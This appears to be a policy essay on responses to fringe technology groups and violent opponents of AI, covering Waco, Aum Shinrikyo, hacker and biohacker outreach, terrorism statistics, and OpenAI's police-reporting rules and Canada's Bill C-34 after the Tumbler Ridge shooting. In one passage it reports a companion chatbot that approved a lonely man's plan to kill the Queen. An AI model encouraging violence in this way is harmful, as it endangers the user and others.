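Whether one group's crime discredits peaceful people with similar views depends partly on who wants to discredit them. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, an American group that disputes mainstream climate science, put Kaczynski's face on a billboard near Chicago with a caption suggesting that he still believed in global warming. The public reaction was so hostile that the institute took the billboard down within about a day. Several corporate donors left the institute, and the episode did not harm environmentalists' reputation.

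Sociologists call the influence of militants on moderates the radical flank effect. Militants may make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole cause look dangerous. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that peaceful civil-rights protests in the 1960s helped the Democrats among white voters and that violent ones helped the Republicans. That research concerns mass protest, so it may not apply to a lone attacker whom almost everyone condemns.

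In Indianapolis, Protect Martindale Brightwood, the group formed to oppose the data centre, had the most to lose from the shooting and condemned it at once, saying "We will not allow violence to define this movement" (Mirror Indy, 2026). Seven months later, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 votes, none of them in Indiana. The shooting plainly did not destroy the cause, but nobody knows how the votes would have gone without it.

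Campaigners against advanced AI are more exposed. Moreno-Gama's lawyer told Associated Press that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI. The statement was meant to help him, but people could also infer from it that peaceful advocacy leads to firebombs. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues against that inference, describing campaigns such as Pause AI and Stop AI as genuine public concern that does not necessarily lead to radicalisation. The campaigns have many supporters but only one person has been brought to court, which supports the institute's view.

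The damage is probably greatest where the public knows nobody else in the field. Opponents of data centres are neighbours, shopkeepers and farmers, and one gunman does not change what people think of them. A company founded by a man who said he had met aliens, by contrast, was the public face of human cloning for a few weeks around New Year 2003. Researchers who wanted to clone cells to study disease had to keep explaining that they had nothing to do with it. Amateurs who retrain AI models or edit genes at home are about as unfamiliar to most voters as those researchers were.

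## Whether to suppress, tolerate or support fringe technology groups

Few voters know anybody who retrains AI models or edits genes at home, so officials get little guidance from public opinion on how to treat them. Governments can ban a group, keep it under special surveillance, police its crimes like anyone else's, leave it alone, keep in regular contact with it or fund its work. They have tried all of these policies, though more often on religious and political groups than on technical ones.

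| Policy | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Banning or dissolving | France's 2001 law on sects | Convictions of some leaders, but apparently no dissolutions |
| Special surveillance | Aum's successors in Japan, since 2000 | No known attack; about 1,600 members remain |
| Ordinary policing | Montana Freemen, 1996 | Surrender after 81 days |
| Tolerance | Aum before 1995 | Murders, then nerve-gas attacks |
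| Engagement | The FBI and amateur biologists, from 2009 | No known attack, some distrust |
| Funding | The German army and rocket amateurs, from 1932 | The V-2 missile |

These cases are useful mainly for seeing how a policy changed what a group did next. Their outcomes do not show which policy works best, because governments tend to choose harsh policies for groups that already look dangerous.

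### Waco and the Montana Freemen

On 28 February 1993 agents of the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms raided the Branch Davidians' home near Waco, Texas. They suspected members of illegally converting rifles into machine guns. An undercover agent had warned the raid's commanders that the group's leader, David Koresh, knew the agents were coming, but the commanders went ahead. Four agents and six Davidians died that day.

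The FBI then surrounded the building for 51 days. Its negotiators persuaded 35 people to leave, but its tactical commanders cut off the electricity and played loud recordings through the night, sometimes just after people had come out, so the Davidians saw cooperation followed by punishment. In April two scholars of religion, James Tabor and Phillip Arnold, discussed the Book of Revelation on a radio programme that Koresh could hear. He replied that he would surrender once he had written a commentary on the book's seven seals. The FBI saw this as another delay, and on 19 April it used armoured vehicles to push tear gas into the building. Fires broke out and 76 people died, more than 20 of them children. A special counsel concluded in 2000 that Davidians had started the fires. On the second anniversary of the fire, Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, partly in revenge,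 killing 168 people.

The Montana Freemen rejected the authority of the US government, wrote millions of dollars in worthless cheques and threatened local officials. In March 1996 the FBI lured two leaders away from the group's ranch and arrested them. It then watched the ranch from a distance, let relatives and sympathisers act as go-betweens, and asked scholars of religion for advice. It did not cut off the electricity until June. The last 16 people surrendered on 13 June, and nobody had fired a shot.

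The FBI had learned from Waco by the time of the Montana stand-off, but it also had an easier task there. No agents had died at the start, far fewer people were inside, and two of the leaders were already in jail. At Waco, Koresh might never have come out, however long the FBI waited, but the FBI's tactics undermined its own negotiators.

Waiting is also safe only if the people inside cannot do much harm in the meantime. The Freemen had rifles, but a group with a biological agent, or with an AI agent already attacking hospitals, could use the time to do more damage. Aum rushed its subway attack because it expected a raid. The Montana arrests suggest that in such cases police do better to separate the leaders from the dangerous equipment before the group knows a confrontation has begun.

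### Aum's successors and France's law on sects

Japanese police hesitated to investigate Aum before 1995 partly because the pre-war state had persecuted religious movements, and post-war law protected registered religions such as Aum. After the subway attack, police quickly arrested hundreds of members. Courts sentenced 13 to death, and the government executed all 13, including Asahara, in July 2018.

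The state was slower to act against the organisation. In October 1995 a court took away its status as a religious corporation, which ended its tax advantages but still let members meet. The government then tried to ban it under a 1952 law against subversive activities, but an independent commission refused in January 1997 because it did not find a clear enough threat of further violence.

In December 1999 parliament passed a narrower law for groups whose members have committed or attempted indiscriminate mass murder. The commission can place such a group under an order for up to three years. The group must then report its members, property and activities every three months, and officials may inspect its premises without a warrant. The commission has renewed the order against Aum's successors repeatedly, most recently in January 2024, so the current order ends in early 2027. If a group obstructs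 the inspections or hides its assets, the commission can bar it from using buildings or accepting donations for up to six months at a time. It first imposed such limits on Aleph, the main successor, in March 2023.

Aum took the name Aleph in 2000. A former spokesman, Fumihiro Joyu, founded a breakaway group called Hikari no Wa in 2007, and a smaller faction left Aleph later. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency put their combined membership at about 1,600 in the mid-2020s, down from 10,000 in 1995. Most of that fall followed the arrests and public revulsion and came before the 1999 law took effect, and the groups have survived under surveillance since then. Surveillance may have kept them harmless, though the loss of Aum's leaders, chemists and money could explain that equally well.

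Ordinary members also suffered from measures unrelated to the 1999 law. Schools turned away their children, and some towns refused to register them as residents until Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that towns could not do so. The law has two features worth copying. It applies to groups because of a past crime rather than their beliefs, and an independent body must renew each order. Its weakness is that it cannot apply to a group that has not yet attempted mass murder.

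France's law of June 2001 can apply earlier. Parliament passed it after a series of deaths in the Order of the Solar Temple, an apocalyptic group. Sixteen of those deaths occurred in the French Alps in December 1995. The law made it a crime to exploit a person in a state of psychological subjection, and it allows courts to dissolve an organisation if it or its leaders have been repeatedly convicted of crimes. The first person convicted of the new offence, in 2004, was the leader of Néo-Phare, a tiny apocalyptic group. One of his followers had killed himself.

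The offence allows a court to intervene when a leader is harming only members, which is how Aum's violence began. Critics object that "psychological subjection" is so vague that it could cover ordinary religious persuasion. A French parliamentary report of 1995 listed 173 movements as sects, but in 2005 the prime minister told officials to stop relying on such lists. Nobody has shown that the law prevented an attack, and this would be hard to do because any one country has so few violent groups.

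### Hackers, an artist and amateur biologists

Technology groups give a better idea of how an AI hobby community might react. In May 1990 about 150 US Secret Service agents and local police officers searched homes and offices in more than a dozen cities in Operation Sundevil, a campaign against computer hackers. They seized about 40 computers and 23,000 disks but made only a few arrests. Two months earlier agents had raided Steve Jackson Games, a publisher in Texas, and taken the manuscript of a role-playing game about hackers. A court later awarded the company more than $50,000 in damages. The raids led to the founding of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which has defended civil liberties online since.

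Companies and governments later found that they needed the hackers' skills. Many now offer a bug bounty, a payment to anyone who reports a flaw in their software. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited outsiders to attack some of its public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 flaws that the department accepted. The exercise cost about $150,000, and the department estimated that a contractor would have charged over $1 million. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people who test security in good faith. Several AI companies now pay outsiders who find ways around their models' safeguards.

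Bounties give curious people a legal outlet and help the authorities learn about flaws they would otherwise have missed. They have not ended computer crime. The department screened participants before paying them, and a criminal can earn more from extortion than from reporting a flaw.

Biology went through a similar change. In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, called the emergency services because his wife had died of heart failure. The police noticed laboratory equipment that he used for art about biotechnology, and called the FBI. Agents in protective suits searched the house. The bacteria they found were harmless and commonly used in teaching, and a grand jury did not charge him with bioterrorism. Prosecutors instead charged him and Robert Ferrell, the geneticist who had obtained the bacteria for him, with mail and wire fraud over samples worth $256. Ferrell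 pleaded guilty to a minor offence. A judge dismissed the case against Kurtz in April 2008.

The police had reason to ask what the equipment was for, but the authorities should have stopped investigating once they had a good answer. A home laboratory looks sinister mainly to people who have never seen one, and in 2004 the FBI had few contacts who could tell its agents what was normal.

Around 2009, the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction began making such contacts. Edward You, an agent who had trained as a biologist, attended student competitions and visited community laboratories. In 2012 the FBI brought amateur biologists from several countries to a meeting in California. Each FBI field office had a coordinator whom amateurs could call if a newcomer worried them. Some Europeans disliked the idea of reporting to a foreign police force, and others suspected that the FBI was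 recruiting informers.

A 2013 survey of 305 amateur biologists by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, found that only 8% worked exclusively at home, so most already had colleagues who could notice something odd. No amateur biologist is known to have attempted a mass-casualty attack before or after the outreach began, so the lack of attacks since then is weak evidence that it worked. The outreach is better judged by the few agents' time it took and by whether it prevented more cases like Kurtz's.

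### The army and the rocket club

In Germany, official support for a group of amateur rocket builders led to a weapon. The Society for Space Travel, founded in 1927, wanted to send people to other planets, and from 1930 its members tested small liquid-fuelled rockets on waste ground in Berlin. The Treaty of Versailles limited German artillery but did not mention rockets, so the army took an interest in them. The club was short of money during the Depression and agreed to demonstrate a rocket for army officers in 1932.

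The rocket flew badly, but one of the members, the 20-year-old Wernher von Braun, impressed the officers. The army hired him that year and paid for his secret doctoral research. After the Nazis took power, the army had the authorities suppress the remaining amateur groups and public discussion of rocketry. Von Braun's team went on to build the V-2. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates in *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995) that V-2s killed about 5,000 people, mostly civilians, and that twice as many prisoners died making them.

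Funding could help a group with hidden violent aims, but it can also give a sponsor with violent aims the skills of a group that has none, as happened with the rocket club. A military or intelligence agency that pays AI hobbyists today could likewise use their skills for its own purposes, and it could do more with them than a cult could. This danger is smaller if a civilian body provides the money, the results are public, and members can refuse later work without losing their laboratory.

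Amateur rocketry in the United States turned out better. In the late 1950s, after the launch of the Sputnik satellite inspired many teenagers to mix their own propellants, hobbyists created a national association with a safety code and promoted factory-made motors. These motors let young people fly rockets without mixing propellant, the most dangerous step. An AI equivalent might be a supervised computer system on which amateurs could test a risky model without keeping a copy.

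### What statistics say about crackdowns

In *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of RAND classified 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 244 were still active and 136 had split into other groups. The other 268 had ended, and Jones and Libicki assigned a main cause to each ending.

| Main reason the group ended | Share of the 268 groups |
|---|---|
| It joined the political process | 43% |
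| Police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed its key members | 40% |
| It achieved its aims | 10% |
| Military force defeated it | 7% |

They concluded that police work was much more effective than military force against most groups. The classification simplifies the history, because a group may enter politics after arrests have weakened it. It also compares outcomes without counting how often each approach was tried. If governments used soldiers mainly against large groups that the police could not handle, military force would look ineffective even if it was the best option left.

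Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte (2009, *Criminology*) estimated how six British measures against republican violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992 changed the rate of new attacks. Only Operation Motorman reduced it. In that operation, in July 1972, more than 20,000 soldiers retook districts of Belfast and Londonderry that paramilitaries had closed to the authorities. Overall, the results fitted the idea of a backlash better than that of deterrence.

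In the *American Sociological Review*, Dugan and Erica Chenoweth (2012) compared repressive and conciliatory Israeli actions towards Palestinians, month by month from 1987 to 2004, with the number of terrorist attacks that followed. They also separated actions against particular suspects from those that affected Palestinians in general. Repressive actions were either unrelated to later attacks or followed by more of them. Conciliatory actions were generally followed by fewer attacks, though the effect differed between the first Palestinian uprising, the lull after the Oslo peace accords and the second uprising.

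Neither study could assign policies at random. A government may crack down when its intelligence agencies expect more violence and make concessions when they expect calm, and either tendency would make repression look worse than it is. Force also sometimes works, as it did in Operation Motorman.

These results apply only partly to an apocalyptic group. Dugan and Chenoweth think conciliation works partly through the people whose support terrorists depend on, and Aum had no such people outside its membership. It also had no demand that a government could grant. The 43% of endings in which groups entered politics are therefore a poor guide to what a cult might do, and Aum had already tried politics and lost. If we leave those groups out of Jones and Libicki's figures, policing accounts for about 70% of the remaining endings (40 of 57 percentage points). But religious groups were harder to end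 by any means. By 2006, 32% of them had ended or split, compared with 62% of all groups.

The findings on backlash probably carry over better, though the people who might be alienated are a group's wavering members rather than the wider population. In 1995 Aum had thousands of members who had taken no part in its crimes. Raiding all of them could have pushed them closer to the leaders, while arresting the murderers gave them a reason to leave.

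All three studies also concern groups that had already turned to terrorism, so they provide no direct evidence on peaceful hobbyists. Attack counts don't measure catastrophic risk either. A policy that halved the number of small attacks but made one enormous attack more likely would look like a success in such data until that attack happened.

### When AI companies should call the police

AI companies now have to decide whether alarming words justify action against a particular person, a decision that used to belong mostly to police. Eight months before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI banned the future attacker's account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, but did not tell the police.

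Roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm that wants OpenAI to disclose more. OpenAI's rules at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before contacting police. The company also argued that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person. The ban did not keep the attacker off the service. OpenAI later found a second account that it had failed to detect, according to Freezenet's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting Was Tragic*.

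Imminence is a poor test for the most important dangers here, because a shooting can come months after a threat, and Aum prepared its weapons for years. A better test would be whether the threat is credible and the user has started to prepare, for example by choosing a target, looking for a weapon or recruiting someone. This would rightly exclude many angry people and novelists, but a patient planner might meet the test long before an attack.

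Canadian ministers told OpenAI to change its practice quickly or face legislation, The Logic reports. By 26 February the company said it had made changes that would have led it to report the shooter's messages, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). It is easy to write rules in hindsight that would catch one known case, but harder to know how many other users those rules would also report to the police.

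Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict rule produces 1,000 reports a year, 50 of which concern people who are planning an attack. A looser rule produces 20,000 reports, 80 of which concern such people. The extra 19,000 reports add 30 planners, or about one in every 630. If each report takes an officer one day to check, the extra reports would occupy more than 80 officers full-time. The looser rule could make the public less safe if it took those officers away from better leads, even though preventing 30 attacks would be worth their time.

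Calgary law professor Emily Laidlaw told 620 CKRM that a legal minimum for reporting would probably be close to the policy OpenAI said it already had, because the law would need to be narrow to protect privacy. Geist (2026), a Canadian specialist in internet law, opposes a lower threshold. He would require companies to publish their standards for referring cases and how many disclosures they make to police each year. If those standards proved too strict, he would have government set uniform requirements.

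The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), or Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, is closer to Geist's proposal than to the ministers' threat. It contains no duty to report a chatbot user to the police. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately end the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies must also reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages violence or manipulates users into deeper emotional attachment in ways that isolate them from others. That provision covers much of what went wrong in the Windsor Castle case, where a companion chatbot approved of a lonely man's plan to kill the Queen.

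The bill would require each company to tell a new regulator what criteria it uses, "if any", for notifying the police about a risk of death or serious injury. It would also have to report the number of notifications, the agencies it notified and the circumstances of each case. The public version would leave out the circumstances, and outside researchers could not obtain them either. Citizens could learn that a company had made 500 reports but not whether those reports were sensible. It would help if the regulator also published how many reports the police found justified, a figure that could not easily expose an investigation.

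A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying it has none. But the bill lets the government add measures by regulation for users who express an intention to kill, which could in principle include a duty to report. An opinion article in the Epoch Times warns that penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue would push companies to be too cautious. The government's legal review, the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill may affect.

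No law has yet resulted from the case. On 5 December 2026 the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, which will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The culture minister, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill, but much of the argument has been about age limits and hate speech. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to go further and change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). In July the province was also considering legal action against OpenAI.

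A stricter rule might also drive organised groups to run their own models, which no company can monitor. This is a reason to keep the rule narrow enough that ordinary users don't leave too, while still acting on credible threats.

### Terrorism powers and AI's opponents

Governments will also have to decide whether to treat violent opponents of AI as terrorists. Ordinary criminal law covers the attacks so far. For example, none of the charges against the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home requires proof of a political motive.

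Calling such an attack terrorism can bring longer sentences, as it did for several Earth Liberation Front arsonists in 2007. It can also give the authorities powers over people who have not attacked anyone, so the definition matters. Bill C-34 defines terrorism or violent extremism as ideological violence or property damage that could seriously injure someone, endanger a life or seriously threaten public health or safety. Setting fire to an occupied data centre would meet that definition, but breaking the windows of an empty one probably would not.

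Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 is broader, because serious damage to property can be enough on its own. The British government used it in July 2025 to ban Palestine Action, a protest group whose members had damaged military aircraft. By the end of that year police had arrested more than 2,000 people, most for holding signs in support of the group. If saboteurs from a campaign against data centres wrecked a substation, a government could ban the whole campaign on similar grounds. People who had only signed its petitions would then risk arrest for saying they still agreed with it.

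The United States has no equivalent power to ban a domestic group, but a presidential memorandum of September 2025 on political violence linked anti-capitalism, among other views, to such violence. Many peaceful critics of AI companies hold some version of that view. An investigator who treated it as a warning sign would have millions of suspects and almost no help in identifying which of them were planning an attack.

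### Helping members to leave

Exit programmes help people leave a violent or closed group by offering counselling, housing, protection and help finding work. Norway began one for young neo-Nazis in 1997, and Sweden soon followed. EXIT-Deutschland, founded in 2000 by a former police detective and a former neo-Nazi leader, says it has helped several hundred people and that about 3% returned to extremism.

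That figure does not show how much the programme achieved, since people who ask for help have already begun to turn away. If 10% of them would have returned without help, the programme prevented seven returns in every hundred cases, but if 4% would have, it prevented only one. Researchers could get a better comparison by following people who asked when no place was available, but refusing a place to someone in danger for the sake of research would be hard to defend.

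Helping members leave a group like Aum would have protected the public as well as the members. People who leave can tell the police what is happening inside, as RISE's recruits did in Chicago. Aum's first murder victim was a member who wanted to leave. Full-time members had given the group all their property, so they had no money to start again. After the subway attack, former members formed the Canary Society with the help of Taro Takimoto, a lawyer the cult had tried to kill. They supported one another and encouraged others to leave.

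Courts can make leaving easier even for people who have committed crimes. Ikuo Hayashi, a doctor who released sarin on one of the trains, confessed early and told investigators what he knew. Judges sentenced him to life in prison and the other four who released the gas to death. A member of a group that had lost control of an AI system would need a similar assurance of leniency within hours.

Most exit workers know the ideas and habits of neo-Nazis or jihadists. They would need different knowledge to talk to someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone, especially because many respected researchers share part of that fear. Peaceful campaigners for AI safety might be more convincing, because they can agree about the danger and still explain why violence is wrong and likely to make things worse.

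### Sharing warnings

Proposals made in 2026 mostly concern information. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Juelich, who studied Boko Haram, calls for more research and for closer cooperation between governments, intelligence services and AI developers. She thinks the group's enthusiasm for AI deserves more attention because some members were also open to mass-casualty weapons.

Czerwinsky and Macdonald have a more detailed plan. They want regular channels through which AI companies and social media platforms can share signs of how extremists use their services. These could build on two existing bodies. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group, set up a community for sharing such signs in early 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum already brings together the leading AI developers, though not specifically to discuss terrorism. Czerwinsky and Macdonald would include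 outside researchers and people who work in violence prevention, because small websites popular with extremists are unlikely to join an official channel. They also want developers to publish the results of safety tests tailored to particular kinds of extremist.

Such a channel could keep users banned by one company from moving to another. Sharing a description of a new tactic threatens nobody's privacy, but sharing a list of names could spread one company's mistake about an innocent person to every other service, with no court to correct it. Companies could share tactics freely but pass on a name only if the case is serious enough to report to the police. The company that shared the name would then tell the others if the police found nothing.

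The plan would help least with groups that use downloaded models. Juelich learned about Boko Haram's AI units from people who had left the group, and signals from companies had not made the units public. Funding interviews with former members may therefore provide information that monitoring cannot.

### Which signs justify action

A warning sign is useful if dangerous groups show it much more often than harmless ones do. Suppose a hypothetical country has 10,000 closed or unusual groups, 10 of which are preparing serious violence.

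| Sign | Dangerous groups that show it | Harmless groups that show it | Chance that a group with the sign is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a coming catastrophe | 8 of 10 | 2,000 of 9,990 | 0.4% |
| Secrecy | 9 of 10 | 3,000 of 9,990 | 0.3% |
| A serious violent crime | 5 of 10 | 50 of 9,990 | 9% |
| Unexplained attempts to buy restricted materials | 5 of 10 | 10 of 9,990 | 33% |

Belief and secrecy are common among the dangerous groups in this example but are nearly useless for finding them, because so many harmless groups share these traits. In real cases, Aum and the group at Waco held apocalyptic beliefs, but so did a large part of the American public. A secretive group can be hiding a weapons plant, but a hobbyist can also be secretive to avoid ridicule from neighbours.

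Violence, including violence against a group's own members, deserves the quickest response. More than five years before it attacked the Matsumoto neighbourhood, Aum killed a member who wanted to leave. Police can investigate such a crime fully without special powers or an opinion about the group's religion. They should still concentrate on the people who committed it.

At first, an attempt to obtain dangerous materials justifies questioning the buyer but not a raid. Kurtz's order for bacteria and Aum's orders for chemicals might both have looked alarming, but Kurtz could explain his purchase and show his work. Police have stronger grounds for a search when the buyer lies, uses a front company or returns under another name after a refusal. For AI, comparable conduct would include trying to steal a model's weights or recruiting a laboratory employee to copy them. Downloading a public model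 would not count, since hobbyists do it every day.

Secrecy is a useful warning sign when it accompanies violence or suspicious purchases. If a group has attacked a former member and then rents an industrial building under a false name, police have good reason to ask a judge for a warrant. The group's beliefs can then help police work out what it might want the building for. Beliefs alone justify no more than an open conversation with members, who should be free to decline.
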